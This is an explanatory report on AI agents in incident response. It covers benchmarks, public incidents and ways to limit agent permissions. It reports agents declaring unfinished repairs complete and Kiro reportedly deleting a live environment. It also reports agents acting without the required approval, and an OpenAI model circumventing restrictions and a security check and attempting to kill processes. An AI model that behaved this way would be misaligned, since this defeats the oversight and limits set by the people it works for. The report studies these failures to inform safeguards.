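GPT-5 and some of the other models in this test are now old. The results also depended on the harness. With the same limit on tool calls, GLM-5.1 scored 81 per cent on the shop in a simple loop and 86 per cent in the harness of OpenAI's Codex. On the booking system, the same change raised its score from 55 to 67 per cent. This supports Liu's argument that anyone assessing an agent should test the model and the harness together.

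Lu and colleagues found even larger differences between harnesses. They tested nine with the same model, Qwen 3.5 Plus. The five built specifically for root-cause analysis scored between 43 and 53 per cent, while the four general-purpose ones scored between 65 and 80 per cent. The best general-purpose harnesses let the agent keep querying the data as new evidence turned up, whereas most of the specialised ones restricted what it could look at or fixed its hypotheses early.

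Replacing Qwen with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of the better harnesses raised accuracy from 79 to 90 per cent. The gain was largest on faults that had spread through several services before anybody noticed a symptom. At five services, the greatest distance, Qwen's accuracy fell to 57 per cent while Sonnet's held at 86 per cent. Sonnet cost $4.64 per case and Qwen 21 cents, but the difference is probably trivial to a company in the middle of an outage.

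The 90 per cent figure is for an easier task than the one Wang and colleagues set, because the agent only had to name the faulty service, not explain what was wrong with it. Failed investigations took more steps than successful ones, about 38 against 30 with Sonnet, so engineers on call have some reason to doubt the conclusion of an unusually long one.

### Correct answers without the evidence

For each incident, Wang and colleagues also listed the facts, usually about three, that an investigator would need to observe to justify the diagnosis. GPT-5 named the right fault without collecting all of these facts in 33.1 per cent of cases on the shop and 29.4 per cent on the booking system. It was right in 68 per cent of cases on each system, so nearly half of its correct diagnoses lacked full support.

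In one case, an agent correctly reported that a service was using the wrong port to reach its database. It had seen the connection fail but never checked which port the database used. In another, an agent correctly blamed a delay written into a service's code, but it never opened the code, where it would have found an explicit three-second pause.

Wang and colleagues read 100 such trajectories from three models to check whether the lists were too strict. The agent had established the cause by a valid route missing from the lists in only 5 per cent. In 73 per cent, it had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source, and in the other 22 per cent it had guessed while other explanations were still possible.

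Experienced engineers also recognise familiar faults from a single error message, and that may be enough for a simple rollback. But guessing is easier in the tests than in real life, because the agent receives a list of the permitted answers. And an engineer fixing an incorrect port setting needs to know which port is correct.

The agents in Lu and colleagues' study had a similar weakness. Each agent had to map how the fault had spread from one service to the next, and the researchers scored the map's links from 0 to 1 using F1, which penalises both false and missing links. Even when agents named the right service, their average score never exceeded 0.67. Switching from Qwen to Sonnet produced far more correct answers but hardly changed the quality of the maps.

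Lu and colleagues then worked out why diagnoses failed. The agent never gathered the decisive evidence, misread it, or kept to an unsupported theory despite it. Qwen more often failed to gather evidence, and in 52 per cent of its failures it hadn't compared the incident with earlier normal behaviour. Sonnet searched more widely but misinterpreted what it found, for example by confusing the service that made a call with the service that received it. Both models sometimes took an absence of reported errors as a sign that a service was healthy, although a crashed service may report none.

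Some of these problems can be fixed without a better model. The researchers gave the agent a summary of the available data and prompted it to audit its plan before starting and check its answer against the evidence before committing to it. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all fourteen combinations of model, harness and test data they tried. Amazon's team similarly found that making its agent test rival explanations helped more than any model upgrade. But the most common kind of misreading in the researchers' tests did not become less frequent, so the prompts seem to have helped the agent find evidence more than interpret it.

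### Two incidents at Anthropic

Palcuie describes a success and a failure from Anthropic's systems that illustrate the same difference. On New Year's Eve, server errors on Claude Opus 4.5 began to rise, and he asked Claude to investigate. Claude already had a guide he had written on how a request travels through Anthropic's servers, and a file describing where the company keeps its data.

Within seconds, Claude traced the errors to a fault in the image-processing code. That code had been live for weeks without trouble, so Claude looked at the failing requests and found that the fault occurred when a request contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts had all started sending exactly 22 images that night. Claude then searched for related accounts and found roughly 4,000, created in the same period with the same email template, at about nine a minute. About 3,800 of them had never sent a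 request. Claude told Palcuie that this was fraud and that he should stop looking at the errors.

Palcuie says he would have reported a bug to the team that owns the code and wouldn't have called in the account-abuse team on New Year's Eve. Claude did better because it kept searching for an explanation of its latest finding, and the company's records contained the information it needed each time. This is one case that Palcuie picked because it impressed him, and nobody outside Anthropic appears to have checked it.

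The failure was the recurring cache incident, in which Claude sees requests and errors rise together and recommends more servers. To see why this is wrong, it helps to know that a language model generates text one token at a time, and that each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing everything for each token, the servers save intermediate results in a KV cache. If they lose the cache, they have to repeat prefill, the stage that processes the whole prompt.

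A lost cache therefore creates a great deal of extra work that the servers have no spare capacity for, and requests start to fail. The line that doubles on Palcuie's graph appears to count prefill requests, but Claude reads it as a rise in demand from users. Claude is right that the servers have more work than they can handle, but the extra work comes from the lost cache. Buying more servers leaves the cache broken, and an engineer who accepts Claude's diagnosis may not look at the cache at all.

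Nobody can tell the cause from the graph alone, because a surge of users and a lost cache would both make the two lines rise together. The number of requests arriving from outside should rise if users are sending more, but stay about level if the cache has failed, even as prefill work jumps. An investigator would only check this after thinking of the cache as a possible cause, and Palcuie thinks of it because he has seen this outage many times.

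If he put the cache explanation in Claude's standing instructions, Claude would get this incident right, but he expects it would still confuse correlation with cause in the other 99 situations. He also warns that a new colleague would believe the capacity story straight away. Some of the difference between the two incidents may come from how he asked, since he sent Claude to search the company's records in the first and asked it to explain a graph in the second. Newer versions of Claude may also do better.

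### Repairing a live system

Models often choose an invalid recovery action even after diagnosing an incident correctly. Fu and colleagues cite a separate 2026 test, R2Act, where this happened in 39.5 to 62 per cent of correctly diagnosed incidents. Their own experiment shows in more detail how repairs go wrong.

Each of the 20 tasks involves one or more faults in a running system. Seven tasks use real open-source applications: a business-management program in six and an online shop in one. The other thirteen use a workplace chat system that the researchers wrote and modelled on Slack. In each trial, the agent has an hour to restore the service while simulated users keep using it. The agent can read measurements and logs but can make only the changes that the task permits.

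After the agent finishes, software monitors the service under traffic for three minutes. It then restarts the affected part, or triggers the fault again, to test whether the repair lasts. The agent fails if it damaged protected data or changed anything outside the permitted scope. The agent can't see these checks, and no language model is used for grading. The team confirmed that a scripted correct repair passes every task and that doing nothing fails every task.

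GPT-6 Astra passed 59 per cent of its trials on average across its reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44 per cent. Fu and colleagues give three different figures for the best single setting: 64.3 per cent in the abstract, 65 in the conclusion and 60 in a breakdown by task. The average is safer to use, but with only 20 tasks its margin of error runs from 43 to 74 per cent, which is too wide to tell which of the top two models is better.

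Agents had more trouble completing a safe recovery than finding the repair. They typically made their first correct change after 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 trials, they made every change in the reference repair, but 41 per cent of those trials still failed. In about half of the failures, the agent declared the job done before the service had recovered, often because a backlog or duplicated records remained from the original fault. In nearly all the rest, it failed a safety check, for instance by moving a maintenance job from one unsafe time to another, or by setting a database connection limit correctly and then raising it too far.

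Agents that stopped after the full repair passed 70 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for those that kept making changes. Some of the second group may have continued because their systems were in a worse state, so the extra changes may not have caused the lower pass rate. Partial repairs were a clearer problem. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the repair in 595 trials. They declared the work complete in 549 of those trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

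An agent's report of success is weak evidence even when it has tested the repair. Fu and colleagues modified one task so that an outside program restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had fixed the problem, each time after running a test that happened to succeed before the fault came back. An engineer might make the same mistake, but would probably find out when the next alert arrived.

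More reasoning didn't help much. Moving eight models from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised the pass rate from 39 to 44 per cent, which is within the margin of error, and more than doubled the cost. Some agents also refused the work because their suppliers' safeguards wrongly flagged it as hacking. Retrying usually worked, but an engineer with a failing service may not have time for three attempts.

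GPT-6 Astra passed every trial on three tasks and none on four others, so its success depends heavily on the kind of fault. Because its results were so uneven, Fu and colleagues calculate that it would succeed three times in a row 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 21 per cent if it had a 59 per cent chance on every task. This is encouraging for a company that wants to delegate only certain kinds of repair, but the pattern changes with the model. GPT-6 Astra always passed one task that Opus 5.5 never passed, and never passed another that Opus 5.5 passed 87 per cent of the time.

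Fu and colleagues didn't test human engineers on these tasks, but they cite DBA-Bench, a test that covers only work on live databases. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of the faults in that test, compared with 17.9 per cent for the best automated system.

### When faults keep arriving

In all the tests so far, the agent gets a single incident to work on. But on-call engineers often have to work out from a stream of alerts how many separate problems there are. Tian and colleagues recreated this by introducing about 60 faults over an hour, with around six active at any time. The agent starts a session every two minutes, has 110 seconds to act, and keeps its notes between sessions. Each fault disappears after four to twelve minutes, and the agent gets no credit if it hasn't repaired the fault by then.

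For each fault, the agent earns a third of a point for linking an alert to the right incident, another third for finding the exact cause, and the last third for repairing the fault in time. Each step counts only if the agent also succeeded at the ones before it. The overall score is the average across faults multiplied by 100, so an agent that links every alert to the right incident and then does nothing gets 33. Attempting a forbidden operation halves the overall score.

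The best system scored 41.3. It uses fixed rules to group the alerts and a model to make one decision per session. A script that uses no language model came second with 33.5. It looks up each type of alert in a table and performs the listed action, such as a restart or a rollback. No system repaired more than 2.4 per cent of the faults.

Agents usually acted on the right service but chose a remedy that didn't work. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Code harness identified the right service but tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a third change that the safety rules blocked before choosing the correct rollback. The fault expired two minutes later, before the rollback could take effect. When five of the systems ran on Kimi K2.5, they left users with more errors and delays than they would have had without an agent, but the same five left users better off when they ran on GPT-5.6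 Luna.

These results are worse than a company should expect on an ordinary day. Tian and colleagues chose a load heavier than a normal hour's. When they introduced only five faults and left them in place, a simple agent repaired half of them. It repaired 18 per cent with ten faults and 0.6 per cent with sixty. The shorter runs differed in other ways too, so the extra load can't explain the whole difference. The models were also inexpensive, with a budget of under $8 a run. In Fu and colleagues' trials, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $3.28 per incident, and at that rate sixty incidents would cost nearly $200.

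The strong results for fixed rules seem to contradict Lu and colleagues, who found that agents did best with the fewest constraints, but the difference is probably due to time. An agent with one incident and no deadline benefits from freedom to follow the evidence, but an agent with six incidents and less than two minutes can waste the whole session deciding what to look at. Big outages tend to resemble the second situation, so they may be the worst time to rely on an agent that did well on single faults.

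### What suppliers report

Companies that sell these agents report better results. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has published figures from customers who tried its operations agent before its general release. Customers who join a preview are usually keen on the product, and a supplier has reason to quote the most satisfied ones. The figures are decent evidence that the agent has worked well in some cases. To compare them with the benchmarks, a reader would need to know how many incidents they cover, who chose the incidents, and who decided that each diagnosis was right. If engineers accepted diagnoses because they sounded plausible, unsupported answers like those Wang and colleagues found would count as successes.

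A less flattering figure from OpenAI deserves more weight, since the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The figure excludes failed tasks, so agents must have completed fewer than half of all attempted tasks of that length without help. These were research tasks, and most incidents are much shorter, but a large migration or a difficult outage can easily last that long.

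### How small error rates add up

Long tasks are difficult partly because the chance of an error grows with each step. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing a 50-step task is then 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent. Trials in Fu and colleagues' experiment averaged 68 steps, and at that length the chance would fall to about 50 per cent. To complete 95 per cent of 50-step tasks, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

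The steps in a real task aren't independent. An agent can notice a failed command and try again, which makes the true figure better than the calculated one. It can also adopt a wrong theory early and interpret everything afterwards to fit it, as Claude does with the cache, and then checking more graphs may only make it more confident. The calculation still explains why an agent that looks almost faultless over a few steps can fail a large share of whole tasks.

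Errors also accumulate over many short tasks. With 250 diagnoses a month, about the number Amazon's team reported, 90 per cent accuracy would mean 25 wrong diagnoses. A reviewer who caught 80 per cent of them would miss 5, a little more than one a week.

If a better model raises accuracy to 95 per cent, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 60 per cent of its mistakes, 5 of the 12.5 mistakes in an average month still get through. The company has then paid for a better model without becoming any safer. The mistakes the better model still makes may also be the most convincing ones, which would make them harder to catch.

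### How Google tests an agent before giving it more authority

Google wants much stronger proof of precision before it lets an agent act without approval. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how it gathers that proof, using test data sorted into gold, silver and bronze. By the usual convention in machine learning, experts have checked the gold examples, while the lower grades are cheaper to produce and contain more errors. A company needs both gold and lower-grade data, because experts can't label enough incidents to cover every situation, and a large set of unreliable labels can't show whether an agent is right 95 or 99 per cent of the time.

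Google runs its evaluations every night. An agent's behaviour can change whenever somebody edits its instructions, adds a tool or updates the model, and a nightly test lets engineers catch a harmful change the next morning instead of during an outage.

The agent gets credit only if its proposed mitigation exactly matches the expected one, so a restart is marked wrong if the answer is a rollback. Exact matching is practical because Google's engineers already choose from a fixed set of standard remedies. It also prevents a persuasive explanation from swaying the marking, which is useful given how well models write. But it can be unfair, since a remedy that would work may get no credit because it isn't the expected one.

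The bigger weakness is that an exact match shows only that the agent chose the right action. Fu and colleagues' agents often made exactly the right changes and then failed because they stopped too early or kept going. An agent could do very well on Google's nightly test and still have this problem, so before giving it more authority, Google would also need to watch what it does after the first correct action.

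The number of test cases matters too. An agent that is wrong 1 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting 300 cases in a row right. A company that wants to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent therefore needs about 300 cases without a mistake. Google grants authority separately for each kind of action, so it would need that many for each kind. That is feasible for routine restarts, but even Google may not have 300 examples of a rare and serious failure.

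## What has gone wrong on live systems?

Few failures of agents on companies' own systems have become public, and most of those came out because employees talked to journalists or leaked documents. The accounts have gaps and sometimes contradict each other, but they include circumstances that benchmarks leave out, such as an engineer having more access than intended or a colleague trusting an answer on an internal forum.

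A different thing failed in each case. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), an agent reportedly took a harmful action that its permissions allowed. At Meta, an employee followed an agent's bad advice. At OpenAI, a model went beyond its instructions.

### The Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, some AWS customers in mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, which shows their AWS spending. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product, had caused the outage. Amazon published a rebuttal within a day or so.

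The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's account, in which four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the servers, settings and supporting software that a service runs on. Engineers often rebuild a faulty test environment from scratch without causing problems, but rebuilding a live one leaves customers without service until the rebuild finishes, which reportedly took 13 hours in this case.

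The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Somarouthu's triage agent, which runs on Kiro, has much tighter limits because its unattended sessions can only read.

Amazon blamed the outage on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". The fault was in a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and led to no customer inquiries.

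| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | 13 hours, on a system that customers use | A "brief" interruption to one service in one region |
| Kiro's part | It chose to delete and recreate the environment | A "coincidence that AI tools were involved" |
| What allowed it | The engineer's permissions and no second approval | A role that gave the engineer too much access |
| Second outage | Yes, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer | None at AWS |

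According to both accounts, Cost Explorer went down in December, an AI tool was involved, and one engineer had enough access to cause the outage. An AWS spokesperson also confirmed to Reuters that the service was interrupted.

The accounts differ most on what Kiro did. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Amazon called other claims false, so its silence on this one makes the newspaper's version more likely, although companies often keep such details private. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026), a consultant and frequent critic of AWS, names the AWS tool he says Kiro used to tear down and replace the environment, but he gives no source.

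The size of the outage is also unclear. Amazon hasn't said how long its "brief" interruption lasted. Quinn objects to the comparison with 39 regions because AWS runs its mainland Chinese regions as a separate partition. He says Cost Explorer failed across that whole partition, while Amazon says it failed in one of the two regions there.

Amazon does seem to have had a second incident, though perhaps not at AWS and perhaps not one that customers noticed. In its rebuttal, Amazon called it "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS. But it had already told the Financial Times that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere within Amazon.

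Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. It also trained staff and added other safeguards that it hasn't named. The Decoder argues that these measures don't fit well with the claim of simple user error. That seems a little harsh, since companies often add a review after a purely human mistake. But if one badly configured role had been the only problem, Amazon could have just corrected it. It seems to have concluded that one engineer shouldn't have had so much power over a live system. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, similarly told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, with or without AI.

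### Could any tool have caused it?

Amazon is right that people and ordinary software can do this kind of damage. A typing mistake brought down a large part of AWS and many of the companies that relied on it (King, 2017, *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*). An automated program set off failures that affected Disney's parks and Netflix (Soper and Gillum, 2021, *Amazon says software problem was at root of huge Internet outage*). Amazon blamed another bug in its automation software for a 15-hour outage in October 2025, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. All three were far more disruptive than the loss of Cost Explorer.

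However, Amazon's explanation covers only how Kiro was able to delete the live environment, not how the decision to delete it was made. An engineer with the same role could have deleted it by hand, but would first have had to think that was a good idea. A script would have deleted it only if an author had written that step. If the newspaper's sources are right, the engineers asked for some changes and Kiro came up with the deletion.

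The role was dangerous whoever used it, but how dangerous depends on how often the user picks a destructive plan. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. Other things that agents have reportedly destroyed include a company's live database (ACS, *Gone in 9 seconds*) and the final cut of a television season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

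Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless someone changes that setting. So either an engineer approved the deletion or someone had allowed Kiro to act without asking, and Amazon hasn't said which. If an engineer approved it, Kiro was working at L2 on Google's scale and the reviewer made a bad decision, which fits the description "user error" quite well. If Kiro didn't have to ask, it was working at L3, and the error was the decision to delegate on a system where nobody had established that this was safe.

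A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". This suggests that Kiro didn't request approval before acting, although the employee was describing both incidents together.

The blame may also extend beyond the engineer. Engadget reports that Amazon's leaders wanted 80 per cent of developers to use Kiro every week and tracked whether they did. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a tool for checking code and so had an interest in the result. In that survey, 96 per cent didn't trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before committing it. Nobody has shown that pressure to use Kiro contributed to the December outage, but a company that pushes its staff to use an agent more should expect some of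 them to check its work less.

### Bad advice at Meta

An agent can cause a serious incident without changing a live system. In March 2026, The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* reported such a case based on internal messages and an incident report, and Meta confirmed the incident. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) gives a fuller sequence of events.

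A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent was supposed to show its answer only to that engineer, but it posted the answer on the forum without asking for approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours some staff could see company and user data they weren't authorised to view.

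Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale. A spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that "no user data was mishandled", and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta found no evidence that anyone exploited the access. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that an employee told The Information that other security problems had contributed to the high rating, so the bad advice may have been only part of the reason for the rating.

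Clayton stressed that the agent had only answered a question, and that the incident wouldn't have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had known better or made other checks. He also said a human could have given the same bad advice. The Verge replied that a human might have tested the advice or thought harder before sharing it.

Both points have some merit. The agent didn't open the data to anyone, so a rule against changing live systems would have made no difference. On Google's scale, the agent was doing L1 work, which companies usually treat as the safe place to start. But by posting the answer, the agent removed a check, because the engineer who had asked for the analysis might have noticed the mistake before passing it on.

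Labelling the answer as AI-generated didn't help either. Clayton said that the post carried a disclaimer and that the employee's reply showed they knew they were talking to a bot. People evidently also need a way to check the advice before they act on it, such as a link to the evidence or a test they can run without touching live data.

### Bad advice at Amazon

Amazon's shopping site also suffered four high-severity incidents in one week of the same month, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. In the longest, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon doesn't say which incident this was, so we can't tell whether the tool contributed to the six-hour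 outage.

An outdated wiki can mislead a person too, but someone who asks an agent may never see the page or notice how old it is. An outdated reference document also misled Somarouthu's triage agent.

Press reports on Amazon's internal documents describe a wider problem. A paper prepared for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents with a "high blast radius" going back to the third quarter of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The reference to AI was removed before the meeting, but CNBC and the Financial Times had both seen documents containing the original wording (Fortune, 2026).

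Amazon says that none of the incidents it discussed involved AI-written code, and that the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. This doesn't fully answer the original document, which described a trend over several months, while Amazon was discussing one week of outages. A change can also be "AI-assisted" without containing AI-written code, as happened when the engineer followed the wiki advice. But the original document was only a draft, and whoever deleted the phrase may have done so because it was wrong.

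Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the infrastructure of Amazon's shopping site, wrote that the company hadn't fully established safeguards for the use of generative AI. He said it would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Both statements could be true if the extra friction applies to everyone's changes. That would be sensible, because an engineer who follows bad AI advice can make a change that shows no sign of AI involvement.

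### Going beyond instructions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of safety and alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete or archive, and told it to confirm before acting. Privacy Guides reports that it started deleting them anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. This was one person's inbox, and she has told the story only briefly, but it shows that a written instruction to ask first doesn't guarantee that an agent will.

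OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more serious example. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. During the limited internal use, the model did several things that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed.

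In one case, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only in Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which tell entrants to submit a pull request to a public GitHub repository. OpenAI's restrictions should have prevented it from publishing anything outside the company, but it spent about an hour finding a way around them and then posted the result. Earlier models had given up when the restrictions blocked them.

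The mistake is easier to understand because the two sets of instructions conflicted. An employee might also follow a contest's rules without thinking about a manager's earlier request. But most employees would stop and ask when they found that the company had blocked the website. The model should have inferred from the block which instruction mattered more, but it treated the block as another problem to solve.

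The same persistence was useful when an agent at OpenAI dealt with a failed data export overnight. An unsupervised agent has to distinguish faults from obstacles that somebody put there on purpose. This can be hard during a task, because a broken connection and a forbidden one can look much alike. Making the agent less persistent would reduce the danger, but it would also make the agent less useful for repairs.

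OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. Several later records cite OpenAI's submission, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. The harm was small because the result was only a better way to train a small model. If the AI had published customer data, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

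In another case, the model found that other systems had private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to obtain them. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it worked around the check. It told the user and wrote in its reasoning that it meant to do so. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking individual actions isn't enough for such a model, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

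OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows whole trajectories. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026, the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI reported no further serious attempts to get around its safeguards.

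Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments, but failed. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before taking effect. The "low severity" rating seems to reflect the outcomes of these cases more than what the model tried to do. On a machine that served customers, the second command could have caused an outage.

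The account comes entirely from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it. The model was working on research problems, not repairing live services. But it had real access inside the company, and a model assigned to operations could behave the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which was much more serious, but this happened during a test of the agents' hacking ability, not during delegated work.

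### Why incident counts don't give a failure rate

Outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate because they know neither the number of failures nor the number of tasks. Somarouthu's team published its agent's monthly workload, but companies rarely disclose even that, and nobody has counted the total number of tasks that companies have delegated.

The number of failures is just as uncertain, because companies choose what to disclose, and those that sell agents have a reason to keep quiet about the agents' mistakes. The public learned about the Cost Explorer incident two months late, from unnamed sources, and about Meta's from leaked documents. OpenAI volunteered its account, but only after making repairs and restoring access.

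Failures involving agents may be easier to hide inside a company but also attract more attention once they become public. A short outage of a billing tool in one region of China would hardly have made the news if an engineer had caused it by hand. Quinn observes that AWS usually responds to an ordinary outage with a brief notice and perhaps a summary, and he can't recall it demanding a newspaper correction over one. When reports connected outages to AI, Amazon published two rebuttals in three weeks.

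The same number of known failures can fit very different failure rates, depending on what share of failures companies disclose and how many tasks agents have done. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the public knows of four failures. If companies disclose half of all failures and agents have done 100 million tasks, there were eight failures, or one in 12.5 million tasks. If companies disclose 1 per cent and agents have done a million tasks, there were 400 failures, or one in 2,500 tasks, which is 5,000 times the first rate.

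People also disagree about what to count. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses AI to write the entries in its AI incident monitor. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* lists at least two AWS outages and describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized". Amazon denies the second outage, and the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro to make the changes. The summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) doesn't mention the employee who acted on the agent's advice. A researcher who counted such entries would be treating disputed claims as settled.

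Severity ratings don't solve this, because companies define them differently. Meta's SEV1 is its second-highest level, while Roytburg describes Sev 1 as the highest at Amazon.

An outage can also be "AI-related" without an agent having made a mistake. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some outages in November 2026 came from patches that companies had rushed to install after AI found security flaws in their software. AI played a part in those outages, but the failure was in how people fixed the flaws. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) also links outages to the faster discovery of bugs.

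Customers of Microsoft's Exchange Online service lost email for about 24 hours in one of the worst outages that month. *Microsoft Declares "Code Red" After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) doesn't name an agent as the cause. Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats while they searched for diagnostic data spread across different systems. Microsoft now plans to use more agents to help with diagnosis, which critics find alarming. But the human response was slow, and a company deciding whether to delegate needs to know how often agents fail compared with the people who would otherwise do the work.

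Lists of known cases are still useful for learning what kinds of failure are possible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, maintains and updates one called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In 25 of the incidents, an agent both went beyond its intended scope and was deceptive in some way. In five, it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. The counts don't measure how common such behaviour is, because METR collected the incidents it could find rather than a random sample of all the work that agents do.

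OpenAI has published one of the few counts of problems that also gives the total number of cases monitored. IT Brief UK reports that the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, or at most about one for every 10,000 trajectories, and many of the alerts came from staff deliberately provoking the model. No real conversation triggered the most serious kind of alert.

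This is reassuring only about misalignment, where a model pursues something its users don't want, because that is what the monitor checked for. An ordinary mistake, such as advice drawn from an old wiki, might not trigger an alert. The figure also leaves out any bad behaviour the monitor missed. OpenAI says the monitor flagged everything employees reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice.

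A useful failure rate would cover one kind of action at a time, such as restarts or configuration changes, and compare agents with people on work of similar difficulty. Amazon is better placed than most to calculate one, because it says it reviews operational incidents whether or not they affect customers. If it also counted the changes that engineers made with and without agents, it could check whether mistakes really are no more common with AI tools.

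## How can an agent's authority be limited?

A company that doesn't know how often its agent will make mistakes can still limit the damage from each one. Before the agent starts work, the company can restrict what it can reach. It can also set up checks on each change as the agent makes it. These limits don't improve the agent's judgement, and none covers every failure, so a company needs several.

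### Why a written instruction is weak

The easiest limit to set is an instruction to the agent, such as "don't touch the live database". Agents sometimes ignore these, as Summer Yue found with her inbox and OpenAI found when its model published a result outside Slack. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, gives two reasons not to rely on instructions. A model may choose an unsafe action on its own, or obey text that an attacker has planted in something it reads, such as a customer's support ticket. Permissions don't depend on the model, because a database that rejects the agent's credentials will block the agent regardless of what it has read or decided.

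*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models use more power than a task needs. The researchers gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools that could do the job, though three had far more power than it required. To change an employee's manager, for instance, a model could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database and skip the validation. The ordinary tools returned a temporary error the first time. In more than 30 per cent of tasks, six of the models used an overpowered tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

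The errors led agents to choose overpowered tools more often. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. This is worrying for operations, where an agent spends much of its time on systems that are already failing. Infrastructure tasks also had some of the highest rates of this behaviour.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, then gave models the same tasks with a written instruction to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry a failed tool before using a more powerful one. The share of tasks in which Qwen3.5-397B used an overpowered tool at any point fell from 77.2 to 53.5 per cent, and GPT-5.2's share fell from 16.0 to 4.8 per cent. DeepSeek-v3.2's share rose from 62.9 to 67.3 per cent, probably because the instruction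 also led it to attempt tasks it would otherwise have abandoned.

Combining the instruction with labels showing each tool's level of power reduced Qwen's share further, to 39.3 per cent. Newer models may follow the instruction more reliably. But the share would have been zero for every model if the harness hadn't offered the three overpowered tools.

Training has a similar limitation. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use less authority, which cut its excess use by about 7 percentage points in a follow-up test. They conclude that such training is a useful addition to enforced permissions but doesn't replace them.

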